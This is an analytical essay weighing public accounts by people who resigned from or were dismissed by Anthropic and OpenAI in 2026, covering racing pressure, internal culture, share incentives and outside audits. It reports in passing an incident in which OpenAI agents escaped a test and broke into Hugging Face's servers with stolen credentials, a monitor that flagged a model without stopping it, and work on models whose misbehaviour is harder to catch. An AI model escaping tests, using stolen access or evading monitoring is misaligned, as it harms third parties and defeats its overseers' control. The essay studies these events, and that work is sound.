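People who leave have a decision to justify too. Zarkesh gave up a senior post and presumably his unvested shares, and he would find it uncomfortable to learn that he had been wrong to go. But he also had a financial reason not to criticize the company. After nearly two years he had probably earned close to half of a normal four-year grant of shares, and he published within weeks of the stock-market listing, when bad publicity could lower their price. He therefore probably means what he wrote.

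A charge of motivated reasoning is hard to answer, because anyone who defends Anthropic can look like further proof of it. Statements a person made before having anything to defend are more useful. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent years studying AI risk, published one, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), two weeks before he started work on Claude's character. He said he would try to stay financially comfortable with leaving the company and with its shares losing value, and admitted that some risk of distorted incentives remained. He showed the essay to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, so it isn't entirely free of the company's influence. But readers can still compare it with his later opinions if his view of OpenAI, or of racing, hardens.

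Faisal, citing Business Insider, reports that Anthropic declined to comment on Zarkesh's letter. The closest thing to an answer came in September, when Jacob Coxon resigned and told Axios that the pressure to race forces companies to cut corners. Some of his colleagues called his criticism "broadly accurate" and Amodei said he agreed with more of it than not, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). That week Joe Benton, who had managed a safety team at Anthropic, raised his own concerns about the race, according to *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reports that researchers who spoke to NPR thought the leading companies in general were too focused on racing.

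These people support Zarkesh on the pressure to race, though some of them may have discussed it with each other. Their complaints do not support his more distinctive claim that Anthropic's staff distrust competitors partly because they need to. Mowshowitz, an outsider, thinks the company's safety culture is "relatively strong" but still inadequate. That could be true whether or not Zarkesh is right about the distrust.

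### Which claims outsiders can check

Both men make claims of several kinds, and the ones that matter most to their arguments are generally the hardest to verify.

| Claim | Kind | What could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A recruiter asked for a pledge of two-thirds of his shares (Vendrov) | A dated event | Recruiting emails; other people hired in 2022 |
| A colleague's remark about motives caused an awkward pause (Vendrov) | A dated event | Only the people at the table |
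| Anthropic removed a commitment to pause (Zarkesh) | A document | Anyone can compare the published policies |
| Leaders were responsive to criticism (Vendrov) | A general climate | Decisions they changed after staff objected; accounts from other early employees |
| Amodei cares deeply about the world (Zarkesh) | Another person's motives | Private messages; costly choices with no commercial benefit |
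| The need to justify racing keeps distrust of rivals alive (Zarkesh) | A cause | An experiment with staff |
| Anthropic has sped up the AI race (Zarkesh) | A cause | Rivals' internal plans from before and after its major releases |

To test the claim about distrust, researchers could write short descriptions of safety decisions that a lab had already carried out, such as delaying a model after a failed test. For each description, they would randomly split Anthropic's staff in half, telling one half that the lab was Anthropic and the other that it was OpenAI. If staff rated the same decision lower when it was attributed to OpenAI, they would be judging the company as well as the decision. Completed decisions would work better than promises, because a person can reasonably discount a promise from someone they have caught lying.

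A gap in the marks could still come from ordinary loyalty, so the researchers would need to repeat the experiment with employees who don't believe that AI is dangerous and who work at Anthropic for the pay or the technology, like Vendrov's teammate at lunch. Those employees don't need OpenAI to be reckless to feel good about their jobs. If they marked OpenAI down as much as the believers did, Zarkesh's explanation would probably be wrong.

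## Public resignations of 2026: Mrinank Sharma and Jacob Coxon

Vendrov and Zarkesh wrote their accounts some time after leaving Anthropic. Two other researchers publicly explained their resignations as they left, Mrinank Sharma in February 2026 and Jacob Coxon in September, before new colleagues could influence what they said. Sharma's letter is affectionate and describes almost nothing that happened at the company. Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, and his post drew more than 100 million views within days.

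### Sharma's letter

Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. He had joined the company two years earlier after finishing a doctorate, and had worked on why AI models flatter their users and on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He posted his farewell letter on X on 9 February, his last day, and reprinted it in *Why I Left Anthropic*, a newsletter post published under the name mrinank.

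Sharma wrote that he had often noticed how difficult it was "to truly let our values govern our actions". He had seen this in himself, in society and in Anthropic, where staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". This is the letter's only criticism of the company, and he cites no decision, date or person. Many readers took the pressure to be commercial, which is plausible, but people in many other jobs, such as nursing or journalism, could say the same of their employers. He also praised his colleagues' kindness and willingness to make difficult decisions. The peril he described came from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was one.

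Sharma's letter is vague partly because of his confidentiality agreements. In a footnote, he says he would like to share two internal documents that discuss the pressures in more detail, but the agreements prevent it. One of them is about strengthening the company's safety mission through transparency and accountability. The documents would be much better evidence than the letter, since he wrote them for colleagues who could have corrected him. He was also proud of his recent work on "internal transparency mechanisms" to help the company live up to its values. He evidently thought Anthropic needed that help, and the company let him work on it.

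The letter quotes a Zen saying and ends with a poem, and Sharma planned to study poetry. He credits these ideas to poets and a Buddhist teacher, not to anyone at Anthropic, so they are weak evidence of religion at the company. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* mocked the letter and suggested that his shares might have just vested. It also quoted a joke by Michal Podlewski, an X user, that the AI safety resignation letter is "now a distinct literary genre". If he is right, people who leave later may be copying the tone of earlier letters, so a shared tone of foreboding would do little to corroborate their warnings. Anthropic did not respond when Gizmodo asked about Sharma's departure.

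### Hitzig's objection to advertising

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on the same Monday. She had spent two years helping to shape how the company built and priced its models, and she explained her decision in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The Indian news site DT Next republished the essay.

OpenAI had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT that week. Hitzig believed people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs partly because they thought it had no ulterior motive, and she worried that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them. She did not think advertising was wrong in itself. OpenAI promised to label the ads, place them below the answers and keep them from influencing what ChatGPT said. Hitzig expected the company to keep these promises in the first version,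 but she thought the revenue would give it "strong incentives to override its own rules", as she believed had happened at Facebook. She proposed several remedies, such as charging business customers more to subsidise free users, or giving an independent board binding power over the use of people's conversations.

The essay doesn't discuss how OpenAI treats employees who disagree. The closest Hitzig comes is writing that the company "seems to have stopped asking the questions I'd joined to help answer", which is a complaint about its priorities. She may have argued freely against the ads, lost and resigned. Outsiders can also check her forecast by seeing whether later ads break the promises. In *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous*, Gizmodo preferred her concrete warning to Sharma's warning about a crisis he didn't name.

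Tech Brew's *One exit after another* grouped Sharma and Coxon with two xAI co-founders who left that week with friendly farewells, and described all four as "loud quitting". Only Sharma mentions the climate inside AI companies, in one sentence, so counting the exits as four complaints about it would be misleading.

### Coxon's two diagnoses

Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher who had studied mathematics, announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post on X on 8 September. He had worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns from enormous amounts of text. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the post.

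He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that is far more capable than people and improves itself. He said that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is over. He attributed OpenAI's behaviour to many staff who "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said Anthropic's staff understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take.

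The two diagnoses don't fit easily with Coxon's general claim about his colleagues' beliefs. If many people at OpenAI have not taken in the danger, many of the people building AI do not earnestly fear it. His claim probably applies best to Anthropic and to senior researchers elsewhere. At OpenAI he seems to have found less shared belief than the popular image of a doomsday sect suggests.

He also knew OpenAI much better than Anthropic. The post mentions three years across the two companies, but Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for only four months, so he must have spent about two years and eight months at OpenAI. The headline of *‘Gambling with our lives’*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026), misleadingly states that he quit over what he saw in three years at Anthropic. Four months is long enough to learn that colleagues accept the race argument, which Anthropic's leaders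 state openly, but it is a short time to learn how the company behaves when safety and speed conflict.

Coxon seems to have recognised this. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about the future effects of that pressure. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh later made a similar argument at much greater length in a letter.

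He does not allege in either the post or the interview that Anthropic punished him or anyone else for doubting. He says that people mainly hold back how afraid they are, and that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit their fear privately.

### What the forfeited shares show

Coxon said Anthropic's staff must stay six months before any of their shares vest, and he left two months short of that. He could have waited until November, received the first instalment and published the same post. He also said he was leaving the industry, so he did not expect a competitor to make up the loss.

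"I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Axios. That is true, but he still owns shares in OpenAI. A ban on developing more capable models would hurt OpenAI, but damage to Anthropic's reputation might help it. He criticised both companies and asked for limits on both, so his shares are not a good explanation for what he said.

Giving up money is strong evidence that Coxon believes what he says, but much weaker evidence that he is right. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 in 100 employees who sincerely expect a catastrophe would resign over it and forfeit their shares, compared with 1 in 10,000 other employees. Such a resignation then has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of sincerity. Suppose also that 30 percent of staff would sincerely expect a catastrophe if AI were that dangerous, and that 20 percent would expect one even if it weren't. The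 chance that a given employee resigns in this way is then 0.307 percent if the danger is real and 0.208 percent if it is not, a ratio of about 1.5. A reader who initially saw a 50 percent chance that the danger was real should raise that estimate to only about 60 percent.

Coxon's fear also began before he worked at either lab, though both may have strengthened it. He came across *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of AI, at school in Oxford, according to *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher warning AI could kill us* (2026). Will DePue, a former colleague, called him a "normal researcher" who understood the risks much as his peers did. That makes him a somewhat better guide to ordinary researchers' opinions than a lifelong campaigner would be, though his resignation was unusual.

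### Hubinger's reply

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the aims people intend), answered Coxon on X the next day. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10 percent within the next decade. He also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) pointed out that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate and not a measurement, and that other serious researchers give far lower figures.

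Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, backed Coxon in a personal capacity. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both men know their own beliefs and can describe those of close colleagues fairly well. But both work on safety, and Anthropic's sales staff may worry less.

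Anthropic's prospectus is useful evidence because the company is legally responsible for its accuracy. Its warning to investors about existential risk mentions concerns raised "within our organization", according to the excerpt on Ban RSI's campaign page *Their IPO. Our lives*. Together with the evidence from Hubinger and Marks, this makes it very likely that a good number of people at Anthropic sincerely have the fear Coxon described.

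They may not expect disaster as soon as he suggested. Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. If his 10 percent were spread evenly over it, the risk by the end of this decade would be 3 or 4 percent, depending on whether the decade ends in 2029 or 2030. But Hubinger said "more than" 10 percent and may expect the danger to come early, so the gap between the two views could be small. Anthropic's culture also isn't needed to explain such figures. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similarly bad from AI, and 10 percent when asked specifically about losing control of it.

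A shared fear of AI is not enough to show that the companies are reckless. A surgeon who believes an operation has a 10 percent chance of killing the patient is reckless if the patient is healthy, but not if the patient will probably die without it. Hubinger accepted that the danger is real and that nobody has a solution, but he did not accept that Anthropic makes the danger worse by continuing, and he stayed. Marks explained that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. This supports Coxon's account of the race but does not show whether racing is justified. To decide that, an outsider would have to judge what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped, and Hubinger knows little more about this than other well-informed people.

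Raemon (2026), an outsider, argued in *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)* that Anthropic's recklessness spreads, because OpenAI would be less committed to self-improving AI if Anthropic were less committed to it. Coxon worked at OpenAI for a long time and might have been able to test this claim about Anthropic's influence on the company, but he doesn't address it in his post.

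Anthropic made no company statement about Coxon's resignation in the first days, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to the Associated Press. Huamani quotes Anthropic's recent promise to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Coxon had given no example of Anthropic breaking that promise. Amodei later said he agreed with more of Coxon's criticism than he disagreed with.

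### Which doubts staff can voice

Hubinger, a senior Anthropic employee, endorsed a departing critic within a day, under his own name, and added that the company had no plan for its central problem. A company that forbade doubt would not want an employee to do this. Hubinger must have expected to keep his job, which is good evidence of what Anthropic tolerates, at least from someone of his rank. This case does not fit well with Lewis Coser's observation that groups fight their renegades fiercely.

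However, Hubinger's reply is evidence about only one kind of doubt. Anthropic was founded on the belief that AI might kill everyone, so he was affirming that belief even as he admitted that the company was not succeeding. Arguing there that the danger is exaggerated, or that Anthropic should stop, would take more courage.

*The pro-Anthropic protest* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes a New York Times essay in which Jasmine Sun reported that some Anthropic employees, "anxious Ants", had asked whether the company should stop training better models even without a guarantee that competitors would do the same. According to Sun, Amodei rejected the idea, arguing that the company could pace itself without such a sacrifice, and "urged staff members to stop listening to outside activists".

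This is the most direct evidence so far that Anthropic's leader has discouraged staff from listening to its critics, which is a sign of closed information. Sun only paraphrases him, and his exact words matter because a chief executive might reasonably tell staff to ignore one misleading campaign. He also gave them reasons, and she does not say that anyone suffered for asking. But after hearing this, an employee who admires Amodei may find it harder to take an activist's argument seriously, and activists are among the few people who argue that Anthropic should stop.

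### Alarm as marketing

Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction because it makes their products seem all-powerful. A Financial Times analysis, reported in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), found that 5 in every 1,000 words Anthropic and Amodei published in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI and Altman. Pho (2026), in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, described the technology's capacity for disaster as part of the selling point in Anthropic's listing papers.

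If the alarm were only marketing, executives should sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon reports the reverse and insists the fear is "not a marketing stunt". Private messages could confirm or refute him, but until someone produces them, the main evidence is his word and Marks's remark about senior staff. Hubinger's admission would also be odd marketing, because a company preparing to sell shares does not normally want investors to hear that it has no plan for its biggest problem. The talk has also hurt Anthropic, which critics accused of helping to bring about the American ban on foreign access to its newest models in June 2026.

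Sincere alarm can still be good for business, because it attracts recruits who share it and suggests to investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. Anthropic therefore has little commercial reason to discourage that alarm, even if nobody there invented it to make money.

### From employee to campaigner

Axios reported that within a week of resigning, Coxon had agreed to appear at an event with Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. He was becoming what Bromley would call an apostate, someone who leaves a group and tells his story as part of an organised campaign.

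Later that month, Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) challenged his independence. Unnamed sources said that DEY., a public relations firm with many clients in AI safety, was booking his interviews, although he had insisted that he was not working with any third party. One source said the firm had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement. If these accounts are true, the announcement was more planned than it appeared, and Coxon was not fully open about the help he received. Pirate Wires was not neutral, since it blamed him for stirring up "panic". A publicist's work could explain why so many people heard his story, but not why Hubinger agreed or why the shares were forfeited.

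On 5 October Coxon testified voluntarily to the New York City Council, which was considering ten bills on AI. Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, appeared under subpoena. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Coxon said it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path. His resignation post had given no probability. He may have held the same view in September, but the post is the better record of why he left, because he wrote it before the interviews and the campaign.

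His most checkable claim at the hearing was that AI now writes most code at the labs "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". Five days earlier, Kokotajlo had told a Senate subcommittee that AI wrote almost all the code at companies like these. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) supports his warning with a statement by Dan Selsam, a prominent OpenAI researcher, about staff's rapidly growing dependence on AI. Neither man's statement establishes that checking has become careless. Review records could establish this if they showed how long engineers spent on each change and how many faults they missed.

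*‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that policy staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also answered the council's questions, and that none could put a number on the worst-case risk. Hubinger had given one a month earlier. The contrast fits Coxon's complaint that companies speak more cautiously in public, though official representatives have good reason not to guess.

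On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon joined the protest outside its headquarters. The San Francisco Standard reported that he told the crowd "they" should ban recursive self-improvement and shut it down. In September he had been optimistic about agreements between the labs and had said only that a temporary ban might be necessary. Police arrested four demonstrators from a separate group, Stop AI, for blocking the doors.

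Most of the protesters were fond of the company they had come to oppose. Tadepalli, who took part, complained that some signs shared inside jokes with Anthropic's staff and that one, "You said you wouldn't push the frontier", sounded like a disappointed friend. Hu, another protester, said of the staff that "we actually like these people". Many critics and employees in San Francisco still seem to be friends, whereas members of a high-control group usually have to choose between the group and its critics. These friendships make it easier for an employee to hear the case against staying and to leave.

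## OpenAI in autumn 2026: a resignation and three dismissals

OpenAI lost four members of its safety staff around the start of October 2026. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni over their handling of confidential information. Two days later, David Robinson explained in The Atlantic why he had resigned, and said OpenAI's "culture is broken". Robinson wrote about how the company manages danger, while the three dismissed employees wrote to defend their own conduct and a culture they had admired.

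### Robinson's case against trial and error

Robinson had helped build the system he was criticising. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he led transparency work on the safety team. In three and a half years, he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for measuring and limiting the worst risks from its models, and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches.

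Robinson's main argument concerns what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves the safeguards in response. He wrote that this method "guarantees periodic failures" and that "the scale of those failures is growing as systems get more capable" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

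The first claim is true almost by definition, because a company that learns from failures must have some. The second depends on whether safeguards improve faster than the damage from each failure grows. Suppose a lab cuts its serious failures from ten a year to five while the average damage from each rises tenfold. Total damage is then five times as large, even though the engineers have learned from every mistake. The method also stops working if one failure is too large to repair.

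His main example was the test escape that ended in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI revealed in July that a swarm of its agents had got into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials. The fullest account of the essay is Xinzhiyuan's excitable paraphrase, *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*. It adds that OpenAI tightened its security and then had another failure, in which monitoring software raised an alarm but did not stop the model, and someone ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later. By comparison, a nuclear reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down within seconds once readings pass a set limit. OpenAI's logs could confirm or refute the delay, so this is one of Robinson's most checkable claims.

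He wanted AI labs to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough backup and slow planning that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never worked with anyone who had practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe, or of helping a financial system grow without collapsing. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." He also wanted labs to learn how to make models choose safely when nobody is watching, and to do so before building much stronger ones. According to Xinzhiyuan, he thought the push for safety had to come from outside the company because its staff were too rushed to consider major changes.

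The comparison with nuclear power and aviation has limits. Both industries learned much of their caution from accidents, and American nuclear operators founded a safety institute only after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Reactors also do the same well-understood job for decades, while an AI lab builds a new model every few months. Engineers from those industries could probably teach OpenAI a lot about alarms and shutdowns, but less about how a new model might behave. Robinson's call for new research suggests he accepts this.

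### Haste and optimism

Robinson thinks OpenAI hurries and assumes it can fix whatever goes wrong. "My former colleagues are smart, work hard, and try to make good choices," he wrote, but he thought the company wasn't careful enough as it "sprints from one launch to the next". None of the published accounts of his essay mentions reverence for Altman or penalties for people who doubted the mission. Optimism about fixing problems later is common across Silicon Valley, and an employee can share it without holding any particular belief about AGI.

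Robinson's remark about his colleagues' experience describes a kind of selection by career rather than belief. People who have always worked in software may share assumptions about failure without anyone having selected them for those assumptions. OpenAI could check the remark against its employees' CVs, and if he is wrong, it could easily name a few people with the experience he was looking for.

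OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These steps address some of the weaknesses Robinson described, but not his complaints about haste and inexperience.

OpenAI's actions that week were a better answer to Robinson. Constantin reported that the company shelved the launch of its new Astra model after it failed OpenAI's own safety tests. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also stopped training its most advanced models and warned more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. A company that always put the next launch first would not have done this, though Robinson could reply that OpenAI had once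 again found the problem late.

He may have had other reasons to leave. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among other teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes a spokesperson's response: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." If Robinson thought the framework he had drafted was losing influence, he had a professional grievance, but he also had more reason to worry about safety. He was still advertising for someone to edit safety reports on 10 September, so he may have decided to leave fairly quickly.

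Some readers asked about Robinson's money. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that one wanted everyone who resigns from an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose their shares, and that another joked about having earned enough in AI to speak freely. If Robinson received a normal four-year grant of shares when he joined, he had already earned about seven-eighths of it. He therefore probably gave up a smaller part of his grant than Coxon, who forfeited all his Anthropic shares. That makes Robinson's resignation weaker evidence of conviction, but he had little to gain financially by criticising a company whose shares he probably still owned.

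Matias (2026), a researcher, called Robinson one of the wisest and most pragmatic people he knows. This is a reason to take Robinson's judgement seriously, but Matias could not confirm what happened inside OpenAI. Robinson repeated his claim that the culture is broken in an NPR interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026), and also discussed the essay with the journalist Ezra Klein. The interviews brought his account to more people but did not corroborate it.

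### The case against Korbak, Wang and Balesni

Korbak and Balesni had both worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent audit, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identifies Wang as a programme manager on the safety team.

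Korbak and Balesni also worked on "monitorability", meaning how well people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. On 1 September, The Information published an article about a technique behind Astra that might make misbehavior harder to catch this way. Somebody had leaked the story, and OpenAI dismissed the three researchers about a month later.

They published their side on 8 October in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees and its Mission Advisory Council, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each also posted a short statement on X. Nearly everything the public knows about the individual allegations comes from the people answering them:

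| Person | Allegation, and where it comes from | Answer | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR; he says OpenAI told him this orally | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that were still changing | His messages to METR; the policy in force on each date |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email; she says OpenAI gave her this reason | She had permission for recruiting, asked IT to remove the access, and reported an accidental click within minutes | Her requests to IT; the email system's access log |
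| Balesni | He shared material with outsiders; the letter implies this charge but doesn't state what OpenAI told him | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details first | The files he sent; his messages to managers |
| All three | They leaked the story to The Information; the letter answers this among "various versions of events" | They were not the source, and the article undermined their own work | The findings of OpenAI's investigation |
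| Not specified | An allegation about a shared "board-level memo"; the letter calls it a rumour | OpenAI never raised it with them, and they believe it rests on a mistake | The memo's access and sharing records |

OpenAI has been much less specific. On 1 October, it said that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". On 9 October, it said on X that a "thorough investigation" had found they "violated clear policies", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reported that OpenAI called this a "significant breach of trust". OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quoted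 the company as saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three, that it cited their handling of information, and that it brought METR in. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, thought the type of information was crucial. 爱范儿 reported that he did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret, but wanted to know what could justify such a drastic step. Privacy and employment law may limit what OpenAI can say about individuals, but it could probably describe the information in general terms.

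### Clear policies or changing norms

The main factual dispute is whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, but according to the letter, the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both accounts could be partly right if a written rule was clear but staff commonly ignored it during the crisis.

The letter says that Korbak "made every effort" to follow the policies and that Balesni acted "within the company's norms as they stood at the time". Neither statement rules out a breach of a written rule. If colleagues did the same things and kept their jobs, OpenAI enforced its rules selectively. But if either man sent design details to outsiders without a manager's approval, most technology companies would have dismissed him too.

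METR has its own copies of whatever Korbak sent it, so it could check part of his account without OpenAI's help, if its agreement with the company allows that. Balesni says he discussed his work with directors and senior executives and understood that senior people supported it. Inventing this would be risky, because they could easily contradict him. But an executive can support a project without approving every document shared outside the company.

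Wang's case should be the easiest to settle, because a log could show how many of the executive's messages she opened. A single accidental click that she reported within minutes would be a weak reason to dismiss anyone, but opening dozens of messages would be a much stronger one. OpenAI's phrase about a pattern of misconduct doesn't fit a single click, though the company may have been describing the three people together.

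The three went further on X than in their joint letter. Balesni wrote that he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. Wang warned colleagues that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". By her own account, though, OpenAI had given her a reason, which she disputed. In the letter, the three ask OpenAI to let outside auditors work inside the company as promised, to keep its models monitorable and to explain how staff may work with outside organisations, but they don't directly accuse it of retaliation.

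The three dismissed employees agreed with OpenAI's leaders on much. Their letter quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who called monitorability "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". It also cites Altman's promise on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. It would be odd for OpenAI to dismiss people merely for sharing its chief scientist's worries, but executives might object to people acting on them, for example by arranging limits with rival labs that could restrict the next model.

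An ordinary commercial motive could also explain the dismissals. After a leak about an unreleased model, a company would look hardest at the people who talked most to outsiders, who at OpenAI included safety researchers. In that case, OpenAI would have been punishing disclosure, as nearly all technology companies do, rather than doubt about the mission. The public evidence doesn't show whether this explanation is right. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), published on 23 October, describes the conflict as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators. Whistleblower laws probably wouldn't have protected the researchers, since those laws mainly cover reports to authorities and METR is a private nonprofit.

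### Whether the dismissals frightened others

In their letter, the three say that comments about the dismissals, inside and outside OpenAI, had made their former colleagues "afraid to speak". They had been gone for about a week, so they must have heard this from people still at the company or inferred it. They also had an interest in showing that the dismissals had done harm. Still, their former colleagues may well have told them things that they would not tell a manager.

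Dismissals can discourage people from speaking even when the company had good reason for them. Suppose an employee has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks a frank email to METR carries a 0.1 percent chance of dismissal. The expected loss is $2,000. If the dismissals raise that estimate to 2 percent, the expected loss becomes $40,000, and many people would not send the email. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which emails are safe. A clear rule would discourage leaks without discouraging the contact that OpenAI permits.

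Forlini reported that OpenAI employees were still debating the dismissals. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because someone might argue with friends at work and still avoid writing to an outside evaluator.

Comparing behaviour before and after 1 October would give better evidence. OpenAI could start by counting the safety concerns that staff report internally, but the total alone could mislead. In the invented figures below, reports fall by half both when there are fewer problems and when more employees are afraid to report them.

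| Reports in a month | September | November, fewer problems | November, frightened staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 40 | 20 | 12 |
| Anonymous | 10 | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Anonymous share | 20% | 20% | 52% |

A rise in the share of reports made anonymously would suggest fear. An unchanged share would be less informative, because employees who distrust the anonymous channel may report nothing at all. Evaluators such as METR could say whether OpenAI's researchers now reply more slowly or bring lawyers into more conversations. A confidential survey would help most if OpenAI had asked the same questions before the dismissals. Researchers would also need figures from another lab, since that autumn's resignations and rogue agents could have changed how people behaved at every lab.

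### The petition and the mission

According to the letter, Wang coined the term "pacing", which the "Pacing the Frontier" petition later popularised, and 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition. The petition appears to be the July appeal to the US government for tools to pace AI development. If so, OpenAI employees supplied roughly a third of its more than 1,100 signatures.

Hundreds of employees would be unlikely to sign a petition that could slow their company's products if the company enforced conformity. But Pachocki signed the July petition, so others may have felt signing was safe. The 394 signatories were also a minority of the staff, about 8 percent if OpenAI had 5,000 employees, whereas 97 percent signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return. The petition also came before the dismissals, so it can't show whether people became more afraid afterwards. A new petition on the same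 subject would test this fairly if it showed how many of the 394 would still sign.

The letter also praises OpenAI's earlier culture, which is evidence against a long history of enforced conformity. The three say they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that the company encouraged them to consult independent experts. This is a significant concession because people who had just lost their jobs had a strong motive to describe the company as oppressive. But it also helps their defence, which depends on the claim that frequent contact with outsiders was normal.

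Their claim that OpenAI has had an open culture "since its inception" goes too far. Hao found the company secretive in 2019, and until 2024 it pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it. None of the three could have observed the culture for that whole time. Wang, for instance, was an intern in 2019 and returned in 2025, and Balesni was helping to found another organisation, Apollo Research, in 2023.

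Robinson's description of the culture as broken and the letter's description of it as open could both be accurate. Employees may be free to object to a launch even if the company then goes ahead too soon. Robinson worked there for three and a half years, so his complaint about haste covers much of the period that the other three remember fondly.

All three dismissed employees still affirm the mission, which they say "has been central to our lives". They urge their former colleagues to keep holding OpenAI to it, and they end their criticism of the company's decision with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", a sentence executives posted in 2023 when they wanted Altman back.

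People expelled from a devout group often keep the doctrine and accuse the leaders of betraying it, so the dismissed employees' continued belief in the mission doesn't show that OpenAI's culture is healthy. But their letter expresses no personal loyalty to Altman and mentions him only to remind him of a promise. Appealing to the mission was also a sensible tactic, because they were writing to the bodies that oversee safety and advise on the mission.

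## Comparison accounts from OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google DeepMind

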